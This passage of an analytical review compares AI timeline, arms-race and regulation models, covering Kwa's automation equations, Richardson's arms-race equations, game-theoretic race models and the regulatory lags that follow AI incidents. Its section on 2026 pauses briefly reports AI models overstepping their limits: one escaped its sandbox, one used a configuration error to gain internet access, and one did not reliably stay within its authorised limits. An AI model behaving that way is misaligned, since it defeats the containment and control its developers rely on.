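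The median date for the automated coder in Lifland's runs is late 2030, and a tenth of the dates fall after 2062. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, using his own parameter values, got 2029 and moved it back a year to be cautious. These dates are several years later than those from the April methods, mostly because partly automated research gives a smaller boost in the new model.

### Two equations and eight parameters

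Kwa had spent time working out how the AI Futures Model functions and found it very complex. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, he counts 33 parameters and replaces them with eight. He also wanted to avoid relying on the time horizon, since varying one assumption about its growth could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His equations are

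dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = logistic(v × [log(C × S) − log E]),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and log is the natural logarithm. The symbols mean the following:

- S is software efficiency and C is compute, so C × S is the effective compute of the best AI.
- L is human research labour. Like C, it is an exogenous input.
- f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.
- α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) are the returns to labour and compute.
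- β is how much harder software gets to improve.
- E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.
- v is how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Going from 50 to 73 percent takes an increase of e^(1/v).

The term L/(1 − f) applies the earlier 1/(1 − f) rule to labour, since people work only on the tasks AI can't do.

Kwa gives a range for most of the parameters. This example of one step of the model uses f = 0.4, 1/v = 3, α = 0.225, ζ = 0.675 and β = 0.6, which all fit his ranges for January 2026, and sets L, C and S to 1. E is then about 3.4 times the starting level of effective compute. Kwa also assumes that S initially grows fivefold a year, C 2.6-fold and L twofold. If these rates hold for three months, the quantities change as follows.

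| | January 2026 | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency, S | 1 | 1.50 |
| Compute, C | 1 | 1.27 |
| Human labour, L | 1 | 1.19 |
| Effective compute, C × S | 1 | 1.90 |
| Share automated, f | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Research output (starting level = 1) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth of S per year | 5-fold | 4.8-fold |

Effective compute rises 1.9-fold, which raises f from 40 to 45 percent. Research output, the part of the equation before S^(1−β), rises by 25 percent. Extra chips raise it by about 17 percent, hiring by about 4 and automation by only about 2. But improving the software by a given percentage now takes about 27 percent more research, so growth slows slightly. The next step starts from the new values.

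When 1/v is 3, going from 40 percent automation (f = 0.4) to 99 percent requires about 3.3 million times as much effective compute. At the initial growth rate of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), that would take a little under six years, reaching 99 percent in late 2031.

Kwa's simulations give a similar result. He gives the median date for more than 99 percent automation as late 2032 at the start of his note and mid-2032 later on, but he doesn't put much weight on the exact date. By 2035, most runs have research output 300 to 3,000 times as high and software at least 1,000 times as efficient.

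He made three assumptions that he considers conservative. The model has no built-in acceleration in time horizons, only software efficiency that initially grows fivefold a year. AI never does all of the work, however capable it becomes. Tasks can't substitute for one another at all, so automating 90 percent of them speeds up labour at most tenfold, compared with 32-fold for coding in the AI Futures Model. Combining labour and compute in the Cobb-Douglas form is a less conservative simplification, because it means more of either always helps.

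Kwa concludes from this exercise and variations on the AI Futures Model that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down. That seems too strong, because his growth rates for compute and labour are assumptions and the simulations don't include the possibility that the equations are wrong. Kwa has acknowledged that his overall view is more uncertain than the model's output.

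### Where the models agree and where they part

| | AI 2027 methods (April 2025) | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the requirement | Time horizon, or RE-Bench plus gaps | Time horizon, converted to effective compute | Current automation and how fast it rises |
| Role of experiment compute | None | Limits the gain from more coders | Combines with labour, no hard limit |
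| Research taste | Not required of a superhuman coder | A separate skill that AI takes over later | Not separate from other research work |
| Can AI do all the work? | All coding | All coding, then all research | Never quite |
| Milestone | Superhuman coder | Automated coder | 99 percent of AI research |
| Median | 2027 to 2028 (FutureSearch: 2032) | 2029 to 2030 | 2032 |

The years in the last row refer to different milestones. An automated coder can exist while people still choose the experiments, but automating 99 percent of AI research means automating most of that work too. So Kwa's later date is compatible with AI Futures' earlier ones. But the similar dates from the two newer models are not independent evidence, because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took his parameter values from "educated guesses" in other timelines models and from asking around.

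All these models follow the leading AI developer and treat its chip supply as an exogenous input. None includes the economic feedback central to GATE. They all let AI speed up the research that improves it, although this matters less in Kwa's model than one might expect because compute is growing so quickly anyway.

The models also all need to translate progress on something measurable into a share of real work. AI Futures uses the time horizon an automated coder needs. Kwa uses a parameter, v, and his range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 40 to 99 percent automation takes about 1,800 times as much effective compute at the low end of that range and more than a billion times as much at the high end. At the initial growth rates, those increases would take three and eight years, respectively.

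Better measurements of how much AI already speeds up research would narrow this range. If someone had run a good study of this speedup every six months for the past few years, Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from those results than from time horizons.

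## How are races between companies or states modelled?

Race models include rival companies or states, which the forecasting models described so far leave out. Some use stocks and flows, as Forrester did, and others use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two models of the same race can lead to opposite advice.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, wrote the best-known equations for an arms race. If x and y are the two sides' stocks of weapons, then

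dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h.

The reaction coefficients a and b set how fast each side arms in response to the other's stock. The decay coefficients m and n represent the cost of keeping weapons, which restrains each side more as its own stock grows. The constants g and h represent a steady push to arm, from an old grievance for example, that would exist even if the rival had no weapons.

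Suppose the two sides are equal and start with nothing, and each has a decay of 0.2 a year and a constant push of 1. The table shows each side's stock.

| Year | Reaction 0.1 | Reaction 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 191 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

When the two sides are equal, both equations reduce to dx/dt = 1 + (reaction − 0.2)x. At a reaction of 0.1, growth stops once 0.1x equals the push of 1, so both stocks settle at 10. At 0.3, the reinforcing loop between the rivals is stronger than the balancing loop of cost, and the stocks grow without limit. The stocks settle only if the reaction is below 0.2, and just below that value, a small change in the reaction greatly changes the level they reach. At 0.19, they settle at 100.

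If the sides differ, their stocks settle when the product of their reaction rates, a × b, is smaller than the product of their decay rates, m × n. With the same decay and push, if one side reacts at 0.3 and the other at 0.1, the first settles at 50 and the second at 30. One side can therefore end a runaway race on its own by reacting less. Easing the grievances behind the pushes achieves less, because halving both pushes halves the level at which a stable race settles but only delays a runaway one. If both sides react at 0.3, halving the pushes means each reaches 100 weapons after about 30 years instead of 24.

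Both sides follow fixed rules, like Forrester's managers. They don't look ahead or bargain.

### Two nations building autonomous weapons

In 1984, Forrester turned Richardson's equations into a system dynamics model of the American and Soviet nuclear build-up. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities Using a System Dynamics Simulation Model* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) explains that Forrester's model was the starting point for one about autonomous weapons at TNO, a Dutch research institute. A master's thesis, *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), describes the TNO model in more detail.

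Nation A is richer, better armed and more technologically advanced than nation B, but B's economy usually grows faster. Each nation estimates how many autonomous systems the other has, with a delay and an error of up to 25 percent. It multiplies this estimate by the margin of superiority it wants and orders more systems if it has fewer than the result. If each nation wants 1.2 times as many systems as the other, they can't both be satisfied, so they keep ordering. The orders would eventually stop if each were content with 0.9 times as many.

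In the model, this margin changes over time. A nation with better systems than its rival needs fewer of them. Quality depends on how autonomous the systems are and how good their chips, sensors and other technology are. Both improve along S-shaped curves. The modeller sets these curves and economic growth as external inputs.

Wilmes ran the model 5,000 times, simulating 30 years each time and drawing dozens of parameters from wide ranges. A run counted as a race if either nation's defence spending, as a share of GDP, rose by more than 50 percent within five years. About 40 percent of runs did. Races were more common when both nations reacted quickly to each other, and when B started with few weapons but improved its AI fast. The winner was the nation with the larger effective stock at the end (the number of systems multiplied by their average effectiveness). A won half of the runs without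 a race but only about a quarter of those with one.

According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, most runs lead to races, although the results also give a figure of 40 percent. The share of runs with races is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges of starting values. For example, the share of the military budget that goes to autonomous systems starts anywhere between 0.1 and 90 percent. In two thirds of the races, at least one nation spent more than 46 percent of its GDP on defence, a level that Wilmes considers extreme. Only about 13 percent of all runs had a race without such spending. Wilmes argues that the model can still show which conditions lead to races, even if the amounts are unrealistic. But the comparison of runs with and without races includes the extreme races, so some of those conditions may only explain why defence spending reaches extreme levels.

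The thesis also compares strategies. In one, both nations agree to cap autonomy at level 5 of a ten-level scale, the level at which a system carries out its own suggestion after a human approves it. In others, A blocks B's funding for autonomous weapons, B's access to key components and skilled staff, or both.

| Strategy | Runs with a race | Races A wins | Other runs A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 50% |
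| Cap from the start | 24% | 10% | 50% |
| Cap after 15 years | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Cap once either nation reaches level 5 | 32% | 10% | 48% |
| A blocks components and staff | 35% | 18% | 54% |
| A blocks funding | 14% | 54% | 68% |
| A blocks both | 10% | 87% | 85% |

Every version of the autonomy cap that Wilmes and van Waas model reduces the number of arms races, but also lowers A's chance of winning one. They argue that the cap makes arms races worse because nations that can't compete on quality have to compete on numbers. A's lower chance of winning is a reason for A to dislike the cap, but a third party that wanted fewer races would have reason to favour it.

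Blocking the rival works so well because the model assumes that attempts always succeed and cost nothing. Since the definition of a race depends on spending, cutting off funding is also bound to prevent many races. If both nations block each other, there are no races, which Wilmes says is to be expected. A government therefore can't use the model to find out whether an embargo would work. Wilmes mentions that sanctions had limited effect in one case, where Dutch chips ended up in Iranian drones that Russia used against Ukraine.

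The conclusion about ethics also follows from the model's set-up. A's stricter standards are represented by the number of people needed to operate each system, which is between 0.5 and 10 for A and between 0.01 and 2 for B. These operators cost money but add nothing to the score that decides who wins. Wilmes and van Waas suggest that A might reconsider its standards if they seriously hold it back. But stricter standards might help A win if, for example, human supervision prevented expensive mistakes.

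The finding about quick reactions seems more robust, since it appears with and without the blocking strategies. Wilmes concludes that a mediator should try to get both nations to respond more slowly. The response to a rival is also decisive in Richardson's equations, but this is not independent support because the TNO model derives from them.

### Sharing knowledge with a rival

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines when a leading state would share some of its AI knowledge with a laggard in exchange for the laggard giving up the race. The paper is a preliminary draft hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

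Each state has a stock of knowledge. In every period, it chooses whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and may produce a discovery. Research can also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery that goes beyond the leader's knowledge may be *transformative AI*, which ends the race. From then on, each period adds to the winner's payoff and subtracts from the loser's.

Ordinary discoveries also have value. The states split equally the benefit of what they both know, and the leader keeps the full benefit of what only it knows. For example, if each unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period and the leader has 12 units to the laggard's 10, the laggard gets 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 and the leader gets 4.5 + 2 × 0.9 = 6.3. If the leader then makes a discovery and passes on an older one, both gain 0.45. If the leader shares nothing, it gains 0.9 and the laggard gains nothing.

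Sharing one discovery therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period. In return, the laggard does no research, so it can't win the race or cause accidents. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

In one numerical example, both states accept this deal only when the leader is exactly two units ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and at three or more, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The effect requires high stakes. When they reduce the loser's loss per period from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap because the leader has less to fear from a race. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a very large gap prevents a race instead, because a laggard that far behind either takes the deal or drops out.

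In some cases, sharing knowledge with the laggard persuades it to stay out of the race when paying it would not. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the money. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise. For some parameter values, the sharing deal holds even if the leader cannot detect secret research.

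Stafford and Trager prove the result about distant laggards mathematically, but the conditions for the Goldilocks effect rest partly on numerical calculations. The idea that a gap can be too small or too large for a deal is more useful than the figure of two units. Nobody knows how to count units of AI knowledge, so a government couldn't tell from the model whether its lead was in the right range.

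### The choice to accelerate

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a simpler game with no stocks of knowledge. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still develops AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

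Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is a country's expected gain from accelerating alone, before subtracting c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16, and one country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| What the countries do | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 56 |
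| Only the other accelerates | 34 | 24 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |

When c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whether its rival is cautious (66 against 60) or accelerates (50 against 34). Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both were cautious, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*. When c is 20, a country does best to be cautious if its rival is cautious, but it will still accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate. Abraham and colleagues therefore recommend ways for the United States and China to verify each other's restraint.

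In this model, mutual acceleration remains stable even if the risk is enormous, because both countries lose c once either accelerates, and the second adds no danger by joining in. Suppose instead that each country loses 10 if one accelerates and 30 if both do. Mutual acceleration then yields 30, less than the 34 a country gets by staying cautious while its rival accelerates, so one country would race and the other would hold back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a change of this kind would alter the game.

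In a repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and the countries collect a return on ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If they each commit to one pace until AGI arrives, and c is 10, caution is stable as long as it earns at least 6(1 − p)/p more per round than accelerating alone. That is about 0.7 if p is 0.9 and 6 if p is 0.5, so when AGI is far off, a small near-term advantage to caution can be enough. But p is the same whatever the countries choose, so accelerating affects who develops AGI first and how risky it is, not when it arrives. The model therefore can't show how much time mutual restraint would gain, although gaining time is one of the main reasons people propose it.

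The inequality holds for any values of A, B, x and c that fit the assumptions. But the report doesn't estimate any of them, so it can't show whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The two games also differ in how higher stakes affect the race. In RAND's model, a larger advantage for the winner always makes restraint harder, but in Stafford and Trager's it can make a deal possible, because a leader with more to lose will share more to keep its rival out. Better estimates of the stakes wouldn't resolve this difference, which comes from whether the countries have anything to trade.

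### Does information about rivals help?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) analyses an influential one-shot game between several teams. Each team decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the less safety the winner keeps, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. Surprisingly, the danger can also increase when teams know how capable the others are.

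Stafford and Trager attribute the result about information to the assumptions that teams know exactly what they have to do to outdo each other and that being slightly ahead guarantees victory. In their own model, nobody knows how many discoveries transformative AI will take. The states also meet again in the next period, so they can use information to detect and punish cheating, whereas a one-shot game leaves no time for punishment.

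The two models therefore support different decisions for a government considering whether to let a rival inspect its AI projects. Stafford and Trager's assumption seems more realistic while the path to advanced AI is unclear. If the last step became obvious, the older model might describe the situation better.

### Competing over electricity, water and chips

*AI Sovereignty*, a 2026 diagram of how control over AI affects national power, models a race as competition for physical resources. It measures a country's AI capability by its computing power, adding up cabinets of AI chips into data centres and data centres into a national total. Growth depends on chips, electricity, water, skilled workers and data. Some of these take longer to expand than others, so a country with plenty of chips may have to wait for power plants.

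When a rival becomes threatening, a country can increase its own supplies or try to reduce the rival's, for instance through cyberattacks, economic pressure or strikes on data centres. In Richardson's equations, only a side's own costs slow its build-up. In a stock-and-flow model of AI development, rivals can also tighten each other's limits, so a race could slow both down.

The paper suggests that AI capability will follow an S-shaped curve as resources run short. This is a hypothesis, and the paper leaves simulating it to future work. The paper also excludes improvements in training methods that make AI more efficient, although software efficiency is the central stock in most of the forecasting models. A country short of electricity might respond by finding better algorithms, but the diagram does not include this response.

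### Playing the race with people

Researchers also study races through role-play. In the workshop game Intelligence Rising, participants act as governments and AI companies, and facilitators work out what follows from their decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Recurring themes included the difficulty of maintaining international agreements, the importance of cybersecurity, and crises that suddenly changed the course of the game.

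Players in a game can make moves that no modeller wrote into the equations. But nobody can rerun a game with the same people and only one thing changed, as Wilmes could rerun a computer model. The results also depend on who plays and what the facilitators consider plausible. Games therefore seem better for suggesting what a model should include than for showing how often agreements would last.

### Comparing the models with real events

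None of the AI race models has been fitted to data from an actual race. The TNO model comes closest, since its ranges for GDP, defence budgets and existing forces use data from real countries. Its delays and staffing needs are estimates, though, and Wilmes adjusted the technology curves until they behaved as expected.

The TNO model's validation consisted mainly of interviews with experts based in the Netherlands and tests of its behaviour across its parameter ranges. Wilmes also compared the simulated races with three conditions that define a real arms race in Caspary's 1967 discussion of Richardson's work: the nations must feel insecure, have grievances and spend enough on arms to burden their economies. This comparison is a weak test because the simulated races meet the spending condition by definition and Wilmes treats quick reactions as a sign of grievances.

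Stafford and Trager compare their model with the negotiations over the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted other countries to renounce nuclear weapons. According to a 1958 American intelligence estimate, several of these countries could build a bomb within a decade. They demanded something in return for renouncing nuclear weapons, and the final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. This resembles the Goldilocks effect, since these laggards were close enough to a bomb to worry the leaders but too far from one to refuse a deal.

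The case shows that such a bargain is possible, but it doesn't test the model's claim about the size of the gap. That would require comparing it with cases with different gaps, including some where no deal followed. The superpowers also already had nuclear weapons, whereas nobody in the model has transformative AI yet. Stafford and Trager mention a historian, Dane Swango, who disputes that the treaty was a trade of this kind. They also mention studies suggesting that civilian nuclear assistance made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

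The American and Soviet arsenals would be a harder test of the stock-and-flow models. Deployed warheads on long-range missiles increased for most of the Cold War, then fell on both sides from the late 1980s. Richardson's equations can't reproduce this with fixed coefficients, because once both stocks are rising, they either level off or keep growing. To reproduce the decline, a modeller would have to change the coefficients partway through or add whatever changed them, such as a treaty or a new government.

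## How are safety work, public reaction and regulation modelled?

A modeller can also put the treaty or the new government inside the model, as a result of the race itself. In 2026 a team led by Will Petillo at AI Safety Camp, a programme where people work together on AI safety projects, tried this for a pause in AI development. According to *AI Safety Camp 11*, which describes the planned projects, the team wanted to map the ways to an international treaty pausing AI. They used the treaty as a fixed point to reason about, without assuming it was the best possible policy.

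### Three layers and four loops

The team's model has three layers. *Reality* contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. *Perception* contains the harms that AI already causes and those people expect. *Response* contains politics, including public concern, activism, lobbying and regulation. Regulation then feeds back into *Reality* by limiting AI development.

Four main loops run through these layers. Better AI speeds up AI research and attracts investment, as in the forecasting models. It also gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study, but it makes the systems they have to control more powerful. Harm from AI angers the public, which leads to regulation that slows AI down. Finally, activists speed up the regulatory response to harm while companies with a stake in AI obstruct it, and faster AI development gives those companies more money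 for lobbying.

The team measures everything on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI capability of 1 means full AGI, where many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The scale makes it easy to combine very different quantities, but nobody can look up whether capability today is 0.3 or 0.6.

Every quantity also has to change smoothly, so the model replaces separate incidents with an average rate, which can change the result. Suppose public anger halves every year without new incidents, and the government acts once anger reaches 3 units. If incidents add a steady 1 unit a year, anger levels off at about 1.4 and the government never acts. If instead an incident every four years adds 4 units, the average is the same, but the government acts after the first incident.

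Petillo's team wrote their beliefs about cause and effect into the model and treated an implausible run as a sign that one of those beliefs was wrong. This is a reasonable way to find gaps in an argument, and they say the work exposed assumptions they had never examined. But a plausible run is weak evidence for the model, because they would have changed the model if the run had looked wrong. They see the output mainly as a consistency check. They have not yet done a *sensitivity analysis*, which would vary the parameters systematically to see which results still hold.

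### From an incident to a rule

The team's main finding is that a harmful incident has to pass through many steps before it leads to a rule. People have to hear about it and become angry, their anger has to turn into political pressure, politicians have to respond, and their response has to become a regulation that companies obey. Each step takes time and usually weakens the incident's effect.

The losses multiply, so if each of five steps passes on 70 percent of the signal, only about 17 percent reaches the end. If one step instead amplifies the signal by half, 36 percent reaches the end. This could happen, for example, if the public reacts to what an incident implies about the future as well as to the damage it did, or if politicians go further than voters ask. The team considers this kind of amplification even more important than reducing losses.

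They also think that transparency laws, which may look too weak to matter, could be valuable if they help governments respond sooner. But companies can weaken the signal by making voluntary commitments that seem to remove the need for a law, or by narrowing "safety" to low-stakes problems. These causal stories seem plausible, and part of the team searched the research literature for evidence for and against them, but the size of each loss is still a guess.

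### A capacity and its limiter

The team also built a much smaller model of a capacity that feeds its own growth and a limiter that responds to it. They report three possible outcomes. Capacity grows exponentially if the limiter responds too weakly to the gap between the two, in a straight line if the response exactly matches the rate at which capacity accelerates, and levels off if the response is stronger. One pair of equations that gives these outcomes is

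dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = k(C − L),

where C is capacity, L is the limiter, and a and k are constants. These equations are a reconstruction, and the team's own may look different. Subtracting the second from the first shows that the gap grows at a rate of a − k, so it widens if k is below a and closes if k is above a.

The table shows capacity when it starts at 10, the limiter starts at zero and a is 0.5 a year.

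| Year | k = 0.3 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 53 | 35 | 26 |
| 10 | 170 | 60 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,350 | 110 | 34.5 |

With k = 0.7, capacity levels off at 35. In general, it levels off at k/(k − a) times its starting level, so capacity grows very large before levelling off if the regulator only just passes the threshold. With k = 0.55, it levels off at 110.

Starting late also raises the level at which capacity settles. If the regulator with k = 0.7 does nothing for two years, capacity grows to 27 by then and later levels off at 95 instead of 35. In this model, a late start never makes a successful regulator fail. The team likewise reports that only the ratio of the two rates determines the shape of the outcome, while everything else affects the dates and the final level.

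### When the limiter always responds late

That conclusion depends on the limiter reacting to the current gap. A regulator who learns about the gap late, or needs years to write a rule, reacts to the gap as it used to be. While AI is advancing quickly, each new rule is too weak for the systems it covers by the time it takes effect. Once the rules have caught up, regulators keep tightening them for a while because they are still responding to alarm from earlier years.

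Adding this permanent delay to the equations, with k still at 0.7, gives the following results.

| Delay | What happens to capacity |
|---|---|
| None | Rises to 35 |
| 1 year | Peaks at about 37, then settles at 35 |
| 2 years | Peaks at about 97 after seven years, then swings ever more widely |
| 5 years | Grows without limit |

The swings stop dying out once the delay exceeds about 1.6 years, and beyond about four years the limiter never catches up, even though k is greater than a in every row. With a delay, the outcome therefore depends on the absolute speed of AI progress as well as the ratio of k to a. If a and k were both half as large, the delay could be twice as long before the swings began to grow.

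The falling part of each swing is the least realistic. For AI capability to fall, companies would have to withdraw systems or lose the chips that run them, and even then the knowledge of how to build those systems would remain. A peak of 97 may therefore be close to permanent, which would make the delay more harmful than it is in the model.

### How much safety companies choose to buy

Regulation can also change how much companies spend on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this as a game between competing AI developers. The game has no stocks, so safety work done in one year doesn't help in the next.

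Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning the race, but a disaster costs everyone. Leaving out two constants, the equations are

performance = (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = (compute spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ).

Here, safety is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, and β is a different constant from the one in Jones's equation. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

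Jensen and colleagues model a rise in the price of compute, such as from a government tax. When the developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with odds of 9 to 1 against causing a disaster. If θ is 1.5, doubling both kinds of spending worsens the odds to about 7.6 to 1, so a price that discourages spending helps. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds to 10.7 to 1, so a higher price makes a disaster more likely.

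They also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the probability of a disaster arbitrarily small, because a developer that no longer fears its rivals can be careful. Smaller subsidies can increase the danger, and often do when the developer receiving them is only somewhat more cautious than its competitors.

These results are hard to apply because nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that far less research has been done on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. But the developers in their model change their plans when the policy changes, a response that most of the forecasting models lack.

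### Lucas's critique

Economists faced this problem in the 1970s, when they were using large models fitted to past data to compare government policies. Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such comparisons were invalid, because the models' parameters partly reflect decisions people made under the old policy. When the policy changes, people decide differently, so the parameters change too.

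One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. A model might assume that companies treat the credit as permanent. If they instead expect it to last about a year and not return for several more, they will hurry to buy before it ends. Lucas calculated that the credit could then increase investment by about 4.5 times as much as the model predicts, though he thought a better treatment of delays would reduce that figure somewhat.

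Lucas accepted that the models forecast the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent errors. He argued that this success has no bearing on whether the same models can compare policies over the long run. Some econometricians have since found little sign of the effect he described in practice, and attribute most failed forecasts to other kinds of abrupt change.

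For AI, the relations that could break down include METR's trend in time horizons and the growth rates of compute. Researchers measured them while companies were building larger systems about as fast as they could. The trends already include the ordinary delays of those years, such as testing before a release, so a modeller need not subtract them again. But the trends could break if companies and governments change how they react to danger.

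Companies that expect regulation might start more large training runs or fewer. If they expected a ban on large runs next spring, they might rush to start them this winter, much as GATE's planner stocks up on chips. The AI Futures Model doesn't include this response because its leading company splits compute between uses in fixed proportions. A company that expected repeated pauses might instead shift compute towards small experiments that it could continue during a pause. The model would then be wrong about how much software progress each chip yields.

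### The pauses of 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said the pause was two weeks long. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it restarted training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

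Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. But by late November OpenAI had released a newer model, Astra 6.2, as the blogger thezvi mentions in *AI #196*.

Anthropic then delayed *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, for its next system. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that pretraining would start in January at the earliest instead of November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident prompted the delay and that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects continue, that Anthropic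 is moving more than 100 further employees to safety-related work, and that it will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

These interruptions are short compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. If time horizons double every 4.5 months, as the forecast behind *AI 2027* assumed, a complete six-week halt would leave the horizon about 19 percent shorter than it would otherwise have been and delay every later milestone by six weeks. Anthropic's delay should have a smaller effect, because the smaller projects continue.

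Repeated pauses would cause a longer delay. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. If the leading company lost 25 days of progress every six months, Lifland's 73-month path from a 15-minute time horizon to a ten-year one would take about a year longer. This is an upper estimate, because some research presumably continues during a pause.

The September pause also interrupted the loop through which AI speeds up AI research, because OpenAI stopped using its best models internally. Kwa's model suggests that this loop was not yet very strong. With the example values used earlier, losing all help from AI would reduce research output by only about 11 percent. The same pause in a few years, when AI does most of the research, could reduce output by far more.

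If one company pauses, the date when any company first reaches a milestone isn't necessarily delayed by the full length of the pause. If the leader is two months ahead and stops for six, a rival reaches the milestone about two months later than the leader would have. If the paused company wasn't leading, the date may not change. According to Fudan University, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a pause by a single laboratory would achieve much less than a coordinated one.

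### Did governments slow AI down?

The quickest reactions to risk skipped most of the steps in the AI Safety Camp model, which suggests a long delay between these incidents and any regulation. OpenAI stopped its training without waiting for public anger to produce a law, and Anthropic acted without an incident.

The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, which fits a forecast with no government slowdown. But the US Commerce Department had already forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it pointed out that rival systems already had the same vulnerability.

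Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* criticises the White House's intervention over Anthropic's Mythos model because the government had no specific legal authority to block the model and no concrete threshold for doing so. Without a rule to plan around, each company's response depends on its guess about what the government will do next. Lucas thought nobody could forecast the effects of this kind of policy, but he expected forecasts to work better for rules that everyone understands in advance.

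The proposals from late 2026 are closer to that. Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments before each new round of training, along with outside testing. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a moving cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The cap would rise as safety techniques matured, and a company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold.

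If a government adopted and enforced such a cap, AI would advance only as fast as the slower of capability research and safety research. The forecasting models described earlier have no stock of safety knowledge, so they would miss any delay caused by slower safety research. Both companies have so far only proposed the cap, and they have commercial reasons to want the same limits on their rivals. OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

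### Forecasts with a condition attached

AI Futures makes its 2026 forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. An *unconditional forecast* also has to include the chance that somebody deliberately slows AI progress down.

The two can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50 percent chance of an automated coder by the end of 2030 without a slowdown and a 20 percent chance with one. If a slowdown has a probability of 40 percent, the unconditional chance is

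0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 percent.

Quoting the 50 percent as a plain prediction in effect assumes that a slowdown is impossible. Governments might also speed AI up, with subsidies or by opening public land to data centres. But AI Futures' forecasts are already conditional on the fastest feasible progress, which leaves little room for a speed-up, so removing that condition should mostly move the forecast dates later.

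The modellers reply to Lucas that a conditional forecast is still useful for strategy. A government deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know how soon dangerous systems would arrive if it did nothing. A forecast that included the government's likely decision would be confusing for that purpose. If the forecast leads to a slowdown, the date will pass without the milestone, but the forecast may still have been right about what would have happened otherwise.

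This seems correct, and Lucas accepted conditional forecasting when the conditions are rules that people understand. But the reply is stronger for forecasts without a slowdown than for forecasts with one, because modellers have years of data on AI companies that were racing and only a few weeks of data on companies that had paused. They can therefore estimate the date without a slowdown more reliably than the time a slowdown would gain, which a government would most want to know before imposing one.

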